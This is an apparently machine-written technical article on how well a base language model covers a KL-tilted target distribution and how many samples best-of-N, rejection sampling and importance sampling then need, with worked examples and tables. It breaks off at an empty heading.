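# Coverage of a base language model over an optimal distribution: when it becomes exponentially small and why sampling-only methods then fail

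## Base models, rewards and the tilted distribution

In the theory of language models, coverage is how much probability a pre-trained model already gives to the desired answers. It matters because a common way to improve a model's answers is to sample many, score each one and keep the best, which works only if the samples include good answers. Defining coverage exactly requires two probability distributions over answers, the pre-trained model's and a better one to compare it with.

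### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw from those probabilities supplies the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y made of H tokens y_1, y_2, …, y_H, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as

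π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y_1 | x) · π_ref(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_ref(y_H | x, y_1, …, y_(H−1))

Here π_ref is the base model, meaning the model before the improvement under study ("ref" is short for reference). It has been pre-trained on a large body of text and often fine-tuned as well. Each of the H steps can be a single token or a longer chunk, as in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025).

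With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, too many to list. But it takes little compute to sample an answer from the model or to calculate the model's probability of a given answer.

A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good answer y is for prompt x. It might measure how well people like a reply, whether a proof checker accepts a proof, or whether a program passes its tests. When the reward takes only the values 1 (correct) and 0 (incorrect), the procedure that computes it is called a verifier. In practice, many rewards come from a second model trained on human judgements, and such a model makes mistakes. Those mistakes cause separate problems, but the coverage problem arises even with a perfect reward, so we can assume r is perfect. For a fixed prompt, we can also drop x and write π_ref(y) and r(y).

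### The objective and its maximiser

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why the better distribution should not be defined simply as the one with the highest expected reward. If a single answer has the top score, that distribution puts all its probability on that answer and loses the variety of the original model. They call this distribution collapse, and point to reports of lost fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation.

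The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model. For any distribution π over answers, the objective becomes

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum is over all answers, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an answer the base model can never produce.

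The number β > 0 sets the penalty per unit of divergence from the base model. Suppose the only correct answer has base probability one in a million, and the reward is 1 for it and 0 for everything else. Moving all the probability onto that answer gives a divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8. This raises the expected reward by almost 1 and adds a penalty of 13.8β, so it beats leaving the base model alone only if β is below about 0.07. One can instead maximize the expected reward while keeping the divergence at or below some limit ε. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the two problems are equivalent, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit.

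The distribution that maximises J has a simple formula, and the proof takes only a few lines. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of it. Write both parts of the objective as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

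The expression in square brackets looks like a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(y) for the bracket gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the objective's maximum value is β · log Z.

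This π* is the tilted distribution. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/β), which grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over answers drawn from the base model. The formula is much older than language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) finds it in work on information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. When β is very large, the tilted distribution is nearly the same as the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability moves to the highest-scoring answers among those the base model can produce. An answer with base probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

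The last line of the derivation shows that any distribution π falls short of the best possible value by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). Rohatgi and colleagues conclude from this that doing well on the objective and sampling approximately from π* are the same problem. We can therefore judge a method by how closely the distribution of its answers matches π*, regardless of how it works internally.

### An example with four answers

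Suppose the prompt asks for a short program, the reward is the fraction of two tests that the program passes, and only four programs are possible. A fails both tests and B passes one. C and D pass both, C with the usual method and D with one that the base model rarely generates.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.0003 |
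| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.882 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.098 |

For C at β = 1, the product is 0.09 × exp(1) = 0.245. Dividing it by Z, the sum of all four such products (1.366), gives the entry 0.179.

With β = 1 the tilt is mild. The useless program A is still the most likely answer, and the expected reward rises only from 0.25 to 0.38. With β = 0.1 the expected reward reaches 0.99, and the divergence from the base model is 2.18, compared with 0.07 at β = 1.

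C is nine times as likely as D in every column. The two programs have the same reward, so they get the same factor, and their ratio is the same for every β. D keeps some probability because of the penalty for moving away from the base model. At β = 0.1, putting all the probability on C gives J = 0.759, while the tilted distribution gives 0.772. Concentrating on C moves the distribution further from the base model and barely increases the expected reward.

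### Pass-or-fail rewards

The theory of coverage mostly concerns tasks with a verifier, and there the formulas become simpler still. Let p be the success probability, the chance that one draw from the base model is correct. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is exp(1/β) for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one, so

Z = p · exp(1/β) + (1 − p)

Under the tilted distribution a correct answer y has probability π_ref(y) · exp(1/β) / Z, and an incorrect one has π_ref(y) / Z. Now let β go to zero. If p is above zero, Z grows without limit, and the probability of every incorrect answer goes to zero. For a correct answer, divide the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(1/β):

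π*(y) = π_ref(y) / ( p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β) ), which tends to π_ref(y) / p

That limit is the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. Drawing answers from the base model and discarding the wrong ones produces samples from it. If the verifier in the programming example passes only C and D, then p is 0.10, and the limit gives C a probability of 0.9 and D a probability of 0.1.

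How small β has to be depends on the base model. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Dymetman calculates that a tilted distribution needs a β of about 0.45 to be correct 90 per cent of the time if the base model is right half the time, and about 0.23 if it is right one time in ten. By the same formula, a base model that is right one time in a million needs a β of about 0.06. A fixed β can therefore raise accuracy a lot on an easy problem and hardly at all on a difficult one, which is a good reason to work with the limit.

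Some recent training methods omit the KL penalty. The objective is then just the probability of being correct, so every distribution over correct answers is optimal, whether it keeps all the variety of the base model or always repeats one solution. Dymetman proves that, among these distributions, the conditioned base model is uniquely closest to the base model, at a divergence of log(1/p). It is therefore a sensible point of comparison for methods without a penalty too.

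Training may not produce π*, because π* is the optimum over all distributions and a neural network may be unable to represent it. In Dymetman's toy model, which has 27 possible sequences, nine of them valid, the network could not represent the conditioned distribution. Training it with β = 0.05 put over 99 per cent of the probability on a single valid sequence.

### What a sampling-only method may do

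In the programming example, we can compute π* by hand because Z has four terms. With 10^500 possible answers, the sum has too many terms to compute. We can still calculate π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) for any particular answer, but this doesn't help us find the answers for which it is large. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) therefore defines the practical goal as sampling approximately from the tilted distribution using only draws from the base model and evaluations of the reward.

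A sampling-only method uses only those two resources. Huang and colleagues formalize this as the sample-and-evaluate framework. For a given prompt, the method draws N complete answers from the base model and receives each answer's reward and its probability under the base model. The framework measures the method's computation by N.

The method can return the answer with the highest score (best-of-N), accept or reject answers at random with probabilities that depend on the reward (rejection sampling), or reweight the answers. Soft best-of-N, a reweighting method that Phan and colleagues analyse, picks one of the N answers with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). (Their β is the inverse of the β used here.) Z cancels out of this rule, so it doesn't have to be computed, and as N grows the distribution of the chosen answer converges to π*.

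A sampling-only method cannot use scores for partial answers or outside knowledge of the solution, such as a worked answer, a hint from a teacher or a correct opening line. It can learn that a finished program failed, but not which line went wrong. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a family of methods that fall outside this definition because they adjust next-token probabilities using a score for how promising the text looks so far.

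Best-of-N can still perform well within these limits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest expected reward attainable at each level of divergence for two tasks, safety and summarisation. Best-of-N came close to that maximum, while the widely used training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. But selecting and reweighting only choose among the answers drawn, so if all N are wrong, the output is wrong too. In the programming example, ten draws miss both C and D about 35 per cent of the time, and drawing some more makes that unlikely. But if the base model is right one time in a million, a thousand draws will almost certainly contain no correct answer.

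Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, relate the computation required to the coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y. They informally interpret this coefficient as the number of answers one must draw before getting a high reward by chance. How many draws does a sampling-only method need, and how fast does that number grow as answers get longer?

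## How coverage is measured

Whether a sampling-only method succeeds depends on how much more common the desired answers are under the target than under the base model. For an answer y, write this ratio as

w(y) = π*(y) / π_ref(y)

An answer with w(y) = 1,000 is a thousand times as likely under the target as under the base model. The average of w over draws from the base model is always 1, because the sum of π_ref(y) · w(y) equals the sum of π*(y), which is 1. Measures of coverage differ in how they summarise w, and their values can differ by many orders of magnitude. For most of them, a larger number means worse coverage.

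### The maximum, the average and the average logarithm

The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of w(y). With more than one prompt, Foster and colleagues also take the maximum over prompts. The base model's probability for every answer y is therefore at least π*(y)/C. Exact rejection sampling needs this bound because it accepts each draw with probability w(y)/C, which is a valid probability only if w never exceeds C.

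A gentler measure is the average of w over answers drawn from the target:

average ratio = Σ π*(y) · w(y) = Σ π*(y)² / π_ref(y)

Subtracting 1 from the average ratio gives the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over draws from the base model, which some papers halve. The average ratio also limits the effect of errors in the reward model. If the reward model's mean squared error is ε² on answers drawn from the base model, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute error on answers drawn from the target is at most ε times the square root of the average ratio. With ε = 0.01 and an average ratio of 100, the error could grow to 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that an imperfect reward model can reduce any method's expected reward by a quarter of this bound.

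The KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is the average of log w under the target π*. Log w is a sum with one term per token, so the KL divergence is the easiest of the three to relate to next-token training.

These three measures always come in the same order:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ log(average ratio) ≤ log C

The left inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The right one holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. For the four programs of the earlier example, with β = 0.1, the three values are 2.18, 2.26 and 2.28. They are close because 98 per cent of the target's probability is on two programs with the same ratio, 9.8.

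If the target is the base model restricted to correct answers, every correct answer has w = 1/p, and all three measures equal log(1/p). The choice of measure therefore doesn't matter for a single prompt with a verifier. The measures differ when w varies between answers or between prompts.

Reinforcement learning theory used ratios like these before they were applied to language models. It calls them concentrability, and they compare how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the available data. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) distinguishes a worst-case form from an average-case form. When the only action is to output a complete answer, these correspond to C and the average ratio, respectively.

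### The coverage profile

A single number cannot distinguish a target that is slightly out of reach everywhere from one that is mostly easy with a small part far out of reach. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore use a function of N, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that w(y) ≥ N, for a random prompt and an answer y drawn from the target

Cov_N is the share of the target distribution that the base model under-represents by a factor of N or more. In the programming example, Cov_9 is 0.98 and Cov_10 is zero. Chen and colleagues think of N as the number of attempts in best-of-N, so Cov_N shows how much of the target is still out of reach with N attempts.

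The KL divergence is the mean of log w, and the profile describes its whole distribution. A small mean does limit the tail:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N), for N > 1

The proof uses the function f(t) = t · log t − t + 1, which is never negative. The average of f(w) over draws from the base model is the KL divergence. For t above 1, f(t)/t = log t − 1 + 1/t increases with t, so f(w) ≥ w · (log N − 1 + 1/N) wherever w ≥ N. The average of w over the same draws, counting w as zero where it is below N, is Cov_N, and the bound follows.

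But this limit is weak because it depends on N only through log N. When N is a million, a KL divergence of 5 guarantees only that Cov_N is at most 0.39. If the logarithm of the average ratio is 5, Markov's inequality gives Cov_N ≤ (average ratio)/N, or about 0.00015. Chen and colleagues show that the KL bound is nearly the best possible. If an event has probability p under the target and p/N under the base model, then Cov_N = p, while the KL divergence is at most about p · (log N − ½).

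The profile has a defect of its own, which is that it counts an answer as wholly uncovered once w reaches N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer a smoother quantity, the E_M-divergence:

E_M = Σ max( π*(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0 )

The E_M-divergence multiplies every base probability by M and adds up the amounts by which the target probabilities still exceed the results. If a base model is right one time in a hundred and the target is always right, Cov_50 is 1, as if nothing were covered, whereas E_50 is 0.5. E_M never exceeds Cov_M. Sriraman and Block also argue that the chi-squared divergence is an ad hoc choice, used in earlier work only because that work measured the reward model by its squared error. When they instead measure the reward model by how often it misjudges which of two answers is better, the E_M-divergence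 gives upper and lower bounds on performance that match up to a logarithmic factor.

### Averages and quantiles over prompts

Two recent measures are based on the base model's probability of success on each prompt. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define response coverage as the average of 1/p(x) over prompts, where p(x) is the probability that the base model gives an answer with the highest possible reward on prompt x. Repeated sampling takes 1/p(x) draws on average to find such an answer, so response coverage is this expected number of draws, averaged over prompts. Its best possible value is 1. With a pass-or-fail reward and a target restricted to correct answers, it equals the average ratio, averaged over prompts.

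Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study tasks in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model answers prompt x correctly. Their likelihood quantile at level ε is the largest α (strictly, the supremum) for which at most a fraction ε of prompts have p(x) ≤ α. If the quantile at ε = 0.05 is 0.001, the base model gives the correct answer at least one time in a thousand on each prompt outside the worst 5 per cent. A larger quantile is better. The measure suits questions about overall accuracy, since someone who will accept an error rate of 5 per cent can ignore the worst 5 per cent of prompts.

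When each prompt has one correct answer, the likelihood quantile and the coverage profile contain the same information. In this case w is 1/p(x), so Cov_N is the fraction of prompts with p(x) ≤ 1/N. The profile maps a probability threshold to a fraction of prompts, and the quantile maps a fraction of prompts back to a threshold.

We can also apply these measures to individual steps of an answer. Step-level coverage is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's for a single next step, given the steps before it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu similarly define a token-level likelihood quantile, which replaces p(x) with the lowest probability the base model gives to any token of the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it. For a model that picks uniformly among k tokens, the token-level quantile is 1/k for any answer length, while the ordinary quantile shrinks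 with every added token.

### The price of a rare answer

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the coverage coefficient of the tilted distribution has a simple upper bound. The ratio is

w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The numerator is at most exp(R_max/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of terms that are all at least 1. Therefore

C ≤ exp(R_max/β)

This doesn't mention the base model at all, which seems too good to be true. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, C is at most 22,026, even if the base model is nearly incapable of the task. Take p = 2^−40, the chance of guessing 40 coin flips, or about one in a trillion:

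| β | Bound exp(1/β) | Chance that the target is correct | C | Average ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.00000002 | 22,026 | 1.0004 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 0.0004 | 4.8 × 10^8 | 214,000 | 0.008 |
| 0.036 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 0.51 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^11 | 13.5 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10^21 | almost 1 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 27.7 |

At β = 0.1 the coefficient is moderate because the target is close to the base model. The target multiplies the chance of a correct answer by 22,026, but that chance is still only one in 50 million. A single draw from the base model, made without using the reward, would match the target almost perfectly. At β = 0.02 the target is almost always correct, and C is about 10^12. The exponential bound is far too high here because C cannot exceed 1/p when the reward is pass or fail.

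There is no way round this by choosing a cleverer target. Let q be the probability that a target is correct. Each correct answer has target probability at most C times its base probability, so adding them up gives q ≤ C · p, or

C ≥ q/p

A target that is right half the time, on a problem the base model solves one time in a trillion, has a coefficient of at least half a trillion. Huang and colleagues study a target defined by a chi-squared penalty instead of the KL penalty. Its ratios stay below about 1 + R_max/β, or 11 in this example, but by the same inequality this target is correct at most one time in 90 billion. A small coefficient is desirable only if the target performs well, so we should always report the coefficient together with the target's performance.

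### Two cases where the measures disagree

Suppose a prompt has ordinary good answers with reward 1 and total base probability 0.1, one brilliant answer with reward 2 and base probability 10^−12, and other answers with reward 0. With β = 0.1, the good answers have w = 10 and make up 99.96 per cent of the target. The brilliant answer has w = 220,000, but the target produces it only about twice in ten million draws.

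In the other case, the reward is pass or fail and the target is always correct. The base model answers correctly with probability 1/2 on each of 99 prompts and with probability 2^−40 on the hundredth.

| Measure | One brilliant answer | One hopeless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient | 220,000 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Average ratio | 10.04 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | 0.96 |
| Cov_20 | 0.0000002 | 0.01 |
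| Response coverage | 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^10 |
| Likelihood quantile at 5 per cent | (many good answers) | 0.5 |

A method that never finds the brilliant answer loses almost none of the target's expected reward, so the average ratio and the profile describe the difficulty well, while the maximum overstates it. Huang and colleagues warn that such a gap between maximum and average is common. Models that turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them can have an exponentially large maximum while the average stays nearly constant. Sriraman and Block also consider a bound on every ratio unrealistic for long answers unless the reward is binary. Response coverage is even higher than C here because it counts only top-reward answers as successes, which would be the right measure for someone who would accept only the brilliant answer.

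The average ratio can mislead in the same way as the maximum. In the β = 0.05 row of the earlier table, the average is 214,000, even though 99.96 per cent of the target's probability is on wrong answers that the base model is just as likely to produce.

With the hopeless prompt included, the average of 1/p(x) is about 11 billion, and the other 99 prompts contribute less than 2 to it. If p(x) were zero on that prompt, both response coverage and the KL divergence would be infinite. The profile stays at 0.01 for every N from 3 up to a trillion, which accurately reflects that one prompt in a hundred is hopeless and the rest are easy. The profile suits someone who can tolerate a 1 per cent failure rate, and the average suits someone who must keep sampling until every prompt is solved.

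### Support, and another meaning of coverage

The support of a distribution is the set of answers with probability above zero. A language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. Exponentials are positive, so every token, and therefore every finite answer, has probability above zero unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. Even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random has the proof of a hard theorem in its support. The fact that an answer is in the support is therefore almost no evidence that sampling will find it.

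Some papers use the word "support" more loosely. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu treat a prompt as on the base model's support if the probability the model gives the correct answer shrinks at most polynomially with the answer's length, and as off it if the model does little better than uniform guessing. Under this definition, the claim that training cannot take a model beyond its support is about coverage.

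In experiments on repeated sampling, "coverage" often means the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. This is pass@k averaged over problems, or the average of 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. It increases with k, and higher values are better, whereas a higher coverage coefficient is worse. For the hundred prompts above, this share is 98.9 per cent at k = 10 and would be almost the same at k = 1,000,000. It depends on the same success probabilities as response coverage, but one hopeless prompt can lower it by at most one percentage point.

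### What can be estimated from data

With a verifier, we can estimate p(x) by drawing answers and counting the correct ones. This works when p(x) is large compared with one over the number of draws. If 1,000 draws are all wrong, p(x) is probably below 0.003, but 1/p(x) could be anything from about 330 to infinity. So a finite sample puts no upper limit on response coverage if even one prompt remains unsolved. The same sample is enough to estimate the fraction of prompts with p(x) below 0.01, and therefore the profile at N = 100, but not the profile at N = 1,000,000.

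If there is only one correct answer and its text is known, p(x) is the model's probability for that text, which can be computed without sampling even when it is 10^−12. But most mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions, and the probability of one written solution can be far below the probability of reaching the right result. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest an answer-level profile, which compares the probabilities of the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu estimated likelihood quantiles for the language model Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems, before and after post-training, and both estimates were zero at low enough ε. Because a softmax model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, these zeros mean only that the probabilities were too small for the estimate to detect.

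In pre-training research, the target is often the distribution that produced the training text. Chen and colleagues point out that neither the KL divergence nor the profile can be estimated in general, because we have samples from this distribution but cannot calculate its probabilities. Distillation is an exception, because the target is a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is measurable and is an upper bound on the KL divergence. To choose between several trained models, Chen and colleagues propose a substitute for the profile. They compare each model with every rival by calculating the share of real texts to which the rival gives at least N times the probability that the model does. They then pick the model whose largest share against any rival is smallest.

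Coverage of a tilted distribution is hard to measure because Z is hard to estimate. The natural estimate, the average of exp(r(y)/β) over a sample from the base model, is badly wrong when good answers are rare. In the example with p = 2^−40 and β = 0.02, the true Z is about 4.7 billion. A million sampled answers would almost certainly all be wrong, so the estimate would be exactly 1. Every sampled answer would then appear to have w = 1, and the estimated KL divergence would be zero, the value for perfect coverage.

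## How many samples a given coverage requires

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, a method that John von Neumann published in 1951, turns draws from the base model into exact draws from the target. It requires a number M at least as large as every ratio w(y), and the smallest possible choice is the coverage coefficient C. The procedure is:

1. Draw an answer y from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability w(y)/M.
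3. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

The probability of drawing a particular y and then accepting it is

π_ref(y) · w(y)/M = π*(y)/M

The accepted answers therefore occur in the same proportions as under the target. Summing over all answers shows that each draw is accepted with probability 1/M, so one accepted answer takes M draws on average, or C draws with the best choice of M. As Block and Polyanskiy (2023) explain in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, n draws all fail with probability at most exp(−n/M), so M · ln(1/δ) draws are enough for a success probability of 1 − δ.

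For the tilted distribution, the acceptance step doesn't require Z, because w(y)/C equals exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward of any answer. In the programming example with β = 0.1, the method always accepts C and D, accepts B about one time in 150, and accepts A about one time in 22,000. The coefficient is 9.8, so each accepted program takes about ten draws.

Often r_max is unknown and we have to use an upper limit, which can require many more draws. If we assume a maximum of 1.5 when the best answer scores 1, the number of draws at β = 0.1 goes up by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the extra draws by learning a separate limit for each partly generated output. On a two-dimensional toy problem, their method matched rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer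 queries to the model, and best-of-N with 7 times fewer. On a diffusion language model, the saving over best-of-N was 20 to 40 per cent. The method isn't sampling-only, because it also estimates how promising partial outputs are.

### Best-of-N with a perfect verifier

When the reward is pass or fail and the target is the base model restricted to correct answers, rejection sampling accepts every correct answer and discards every wrong one. It stops at the first correct answer, after 1/p draws on average. Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance. With a perfect verifier it fails only if all N answers are wrong, which has probability

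(1 − p)^N ≤ exp(−pN)

To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

N = ln(1/δ) / p

For 95 per cent success, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so N is about three times 1/p:

| Success probability p | N for 95 per cent success | Time at 1,000 answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10^−6 | 3.0 million | 50 minutes |
| 10^−18 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 95 million years |

Reliability is cheap by comparison. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent success multiplies N by only 2.3, whatever p is.

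The success rate of best-of-N with a perfect verifier is the same thing as pass@N. If we have n sampled answers, c of them correct, we could estimate pass@k by putting c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, but for k above 1 the result is too low on average. An unbiased estimate, for k up to n, is the fraction of all k-answer subsets of the sample that contain at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − (number of ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (number of ways to choose k of the n answers)

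Huang and colleagues show in their work on policy optimization that, over many prompts of varying difficulty, the average failure rate of best-of-N is at most the response coverage divided by N. A failure rate of ε therefore requires at most about (response coverage)/ε draws per prompt. This bound can be far larger than the number of draws needed. In the earlier case of 100 prompts, with p = 1/2 on 99 of them and p = 2^−40 on the last, the bound for a failure rate of 5 per cent is 220 billion draws, but five draws bring the failure rate down to 4.1 per cent. For a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, best-of-N has to solve the last prompt half the time, which takes 760 billion draws, so the bound of 2.2 trillion is reasonable.

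### Best-of-N and the coverage profile

The coverage profile deals with such cases better, since it lets us write off the part of the target that is out of reach. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1, assuming that best-of-N can evaluate the true reward. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and

N ≥ 2M · ln(1/ε)

then the expected reward of best-of-N is below the target's by at most Cov_M + ε.

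For a single prompt, we can see why by altering rejection sampling. We set M below C and accept a draw y with probability w(y)/M, or always if w(y) is above M. This cap removes at most Cov_M of the target's probability. At least half remains, so each draw is accepted with probability at least 1/(2M), and the chance that 2M · ln(1/ε) draws are all rejected is at most ε. The capped method therefore loses at most Cov_M to the cap and ε to the chance that every draw is rejected. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of the same draws, so it does at least as well.

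In the example with 100 prompts, Cov_3 is 0.01. With M = 3 and ε = 0.04, 20 draws are guaranteed to bring best-of-N within 5 percentage points of a target that is always correct. Only five draws were needed, so the guarantee is off by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 44 billion for response coverage.

Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. For any base model, any target and any N of at least 2, there is a pass-or-fail reward on which the expected reward of best-of-N is at least Cov_2N/2 below the target's. To prove this, they give reward 1 to answers with w(y) ≥ 2N and 0 to all others, so the target's expected reward is Cov_2N. The base model gives these answers total probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so N draws include one of them with probability at most Cov_2N/2.

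The reward in the proof is chosen to suit the target, so on a particular task best-of-N may well match a target that the base model covers badly. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct, but the target always gives one correct answer that has a base probability of one in a million. Cov_N is then 1 for every N up to a million, yet five draws contain a correct answer 97 per cent of the time. This mismatch can't happen when the target is the base model restricted to correct answers, which is another reason to use that target for tasks with a verifier.

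### From KL divergence to a number of samples

If we know only the KL divergence, we can still bound the profile. For N above e (about 2.72), the bound derived earlier implies

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε gives N = e · exp(KL/ε). Chen and colleagues therefore estimate that a shortfall of ε requires about exp(KL/ε) samples. They assume that the distribution whose divergence from the base model is KL succeeds at the task with constant probability.

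Dividing by ε makes the required number of samples huge. With a KL divergence of 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10^22 samples. If instead the logarithm of the average ratio is 5, Markov's inequality guarantees that Cov_N is at most 0.1 at N = 1,500. Block and Polyanskiy prove that the exponential dependence on KL/ε is unavoidable for some targets. One such target produces, 10 per cent of the time, answers that are exp(50) times as likely as under the base model, and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is only 4.9, but it takes about 5 × 10^21 samples from the base model to have even a 10 per cent chance of drawing one of these answers.

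Most of this cost disappears if log w(y) is nearly the same for almost all the answers the target produces. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove this in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates an average under the target from n draws y_1, …, y_n of the base model, by weighting each draw:

estimate of the average of f = (1/n) · Σ f(y_i) · w(y_i)

Let L be the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π_ref). For a function f with values between −1 and 1 and a sample of size n = exp(L + t), with t ≥ 0, the average absolute error is at most

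exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > L + t/2)

where P is the probability under the target. If n is only exp(L − t), the method fails even for the constant function f = 1, whose average is 1. The probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

exp(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Both bounds are useful only if log w is rarely far from its mean L. If it typically deviates from L by s, about exp(L + s) samples are enough and about exp(L − s) are too few. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the abstract of Chatterjee and Diaconis's paper mentions only the threshold exp(L), while the theorems are more precise. Without the condition on log w, the threshold can be badly wrong. For the target with a KL divergence of 4.9, exp(L) is about 130.

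The threshold arises because, when log w is close to L for nearly all the target's answers, those answers have a total base probability of about exp(−L). A sample of far fewer than exp(L) draws will therefore probably contain none of them.

Here is an example based on one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's. Suppose an answer consists of 100 independent steps, and each step is right with probability 0.5 under the base model and 0.9 under the target. The measures of coverage then suggest very different sample sizes:

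| Measure | Value | What it would be used for |
|---|---|---|
| exp(KL) | 10^16 | Importance sampling, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem |
| Average ratio | 3 × 10^21 | Importance sampling, judged by its variance |
| Coverage coefficient | 3 × 10^25 | Exact rejection sampling |

The standard deviation of log w is 6.6, so the figure of 10^16 is uncertain by a factor of about 700 in either direction, but it is still far below the other two. Answers with about 99 right steps make the average ratio so large, although the target gets 99 or more steps right only about three times in 10,000. Exact rejection sampling must allow for the single answer in which all 100 steps are right.

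For a tilted distribution we don't know Z, so we use the weights exp(r(y)/β) and divide by their sum. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this version has essentially the same threshold. We may not be able to tell from the sample that it is too small. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines an effective sample size for monitoring the weights, which equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. The earlier sample of a million wrong answers would have an effective sample size of one million, the maximum, because its weights are all equal.

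Soft best-of-N uses these same weights to select one answer at random. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the KL divergence from the target to the distribution of the selected answer is at most

log(1 + (average ratio − 1)/N)

The paper states this in terms of the squared coefficient of variation of exp(r(y)/β), which equals the average ratio minus 1. In the programming example at β = 0.1, about 860 draws are enough to get within 0.01 of the target. The paper also gives a bound that depends only on β and holds for any base model with rewards between 0 and 1, but it would require 550,000 draws for this example. As β shrinks to zero, soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N, and N has to exceed one over the base probability of the best answer.

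### Reward models that make mistakes

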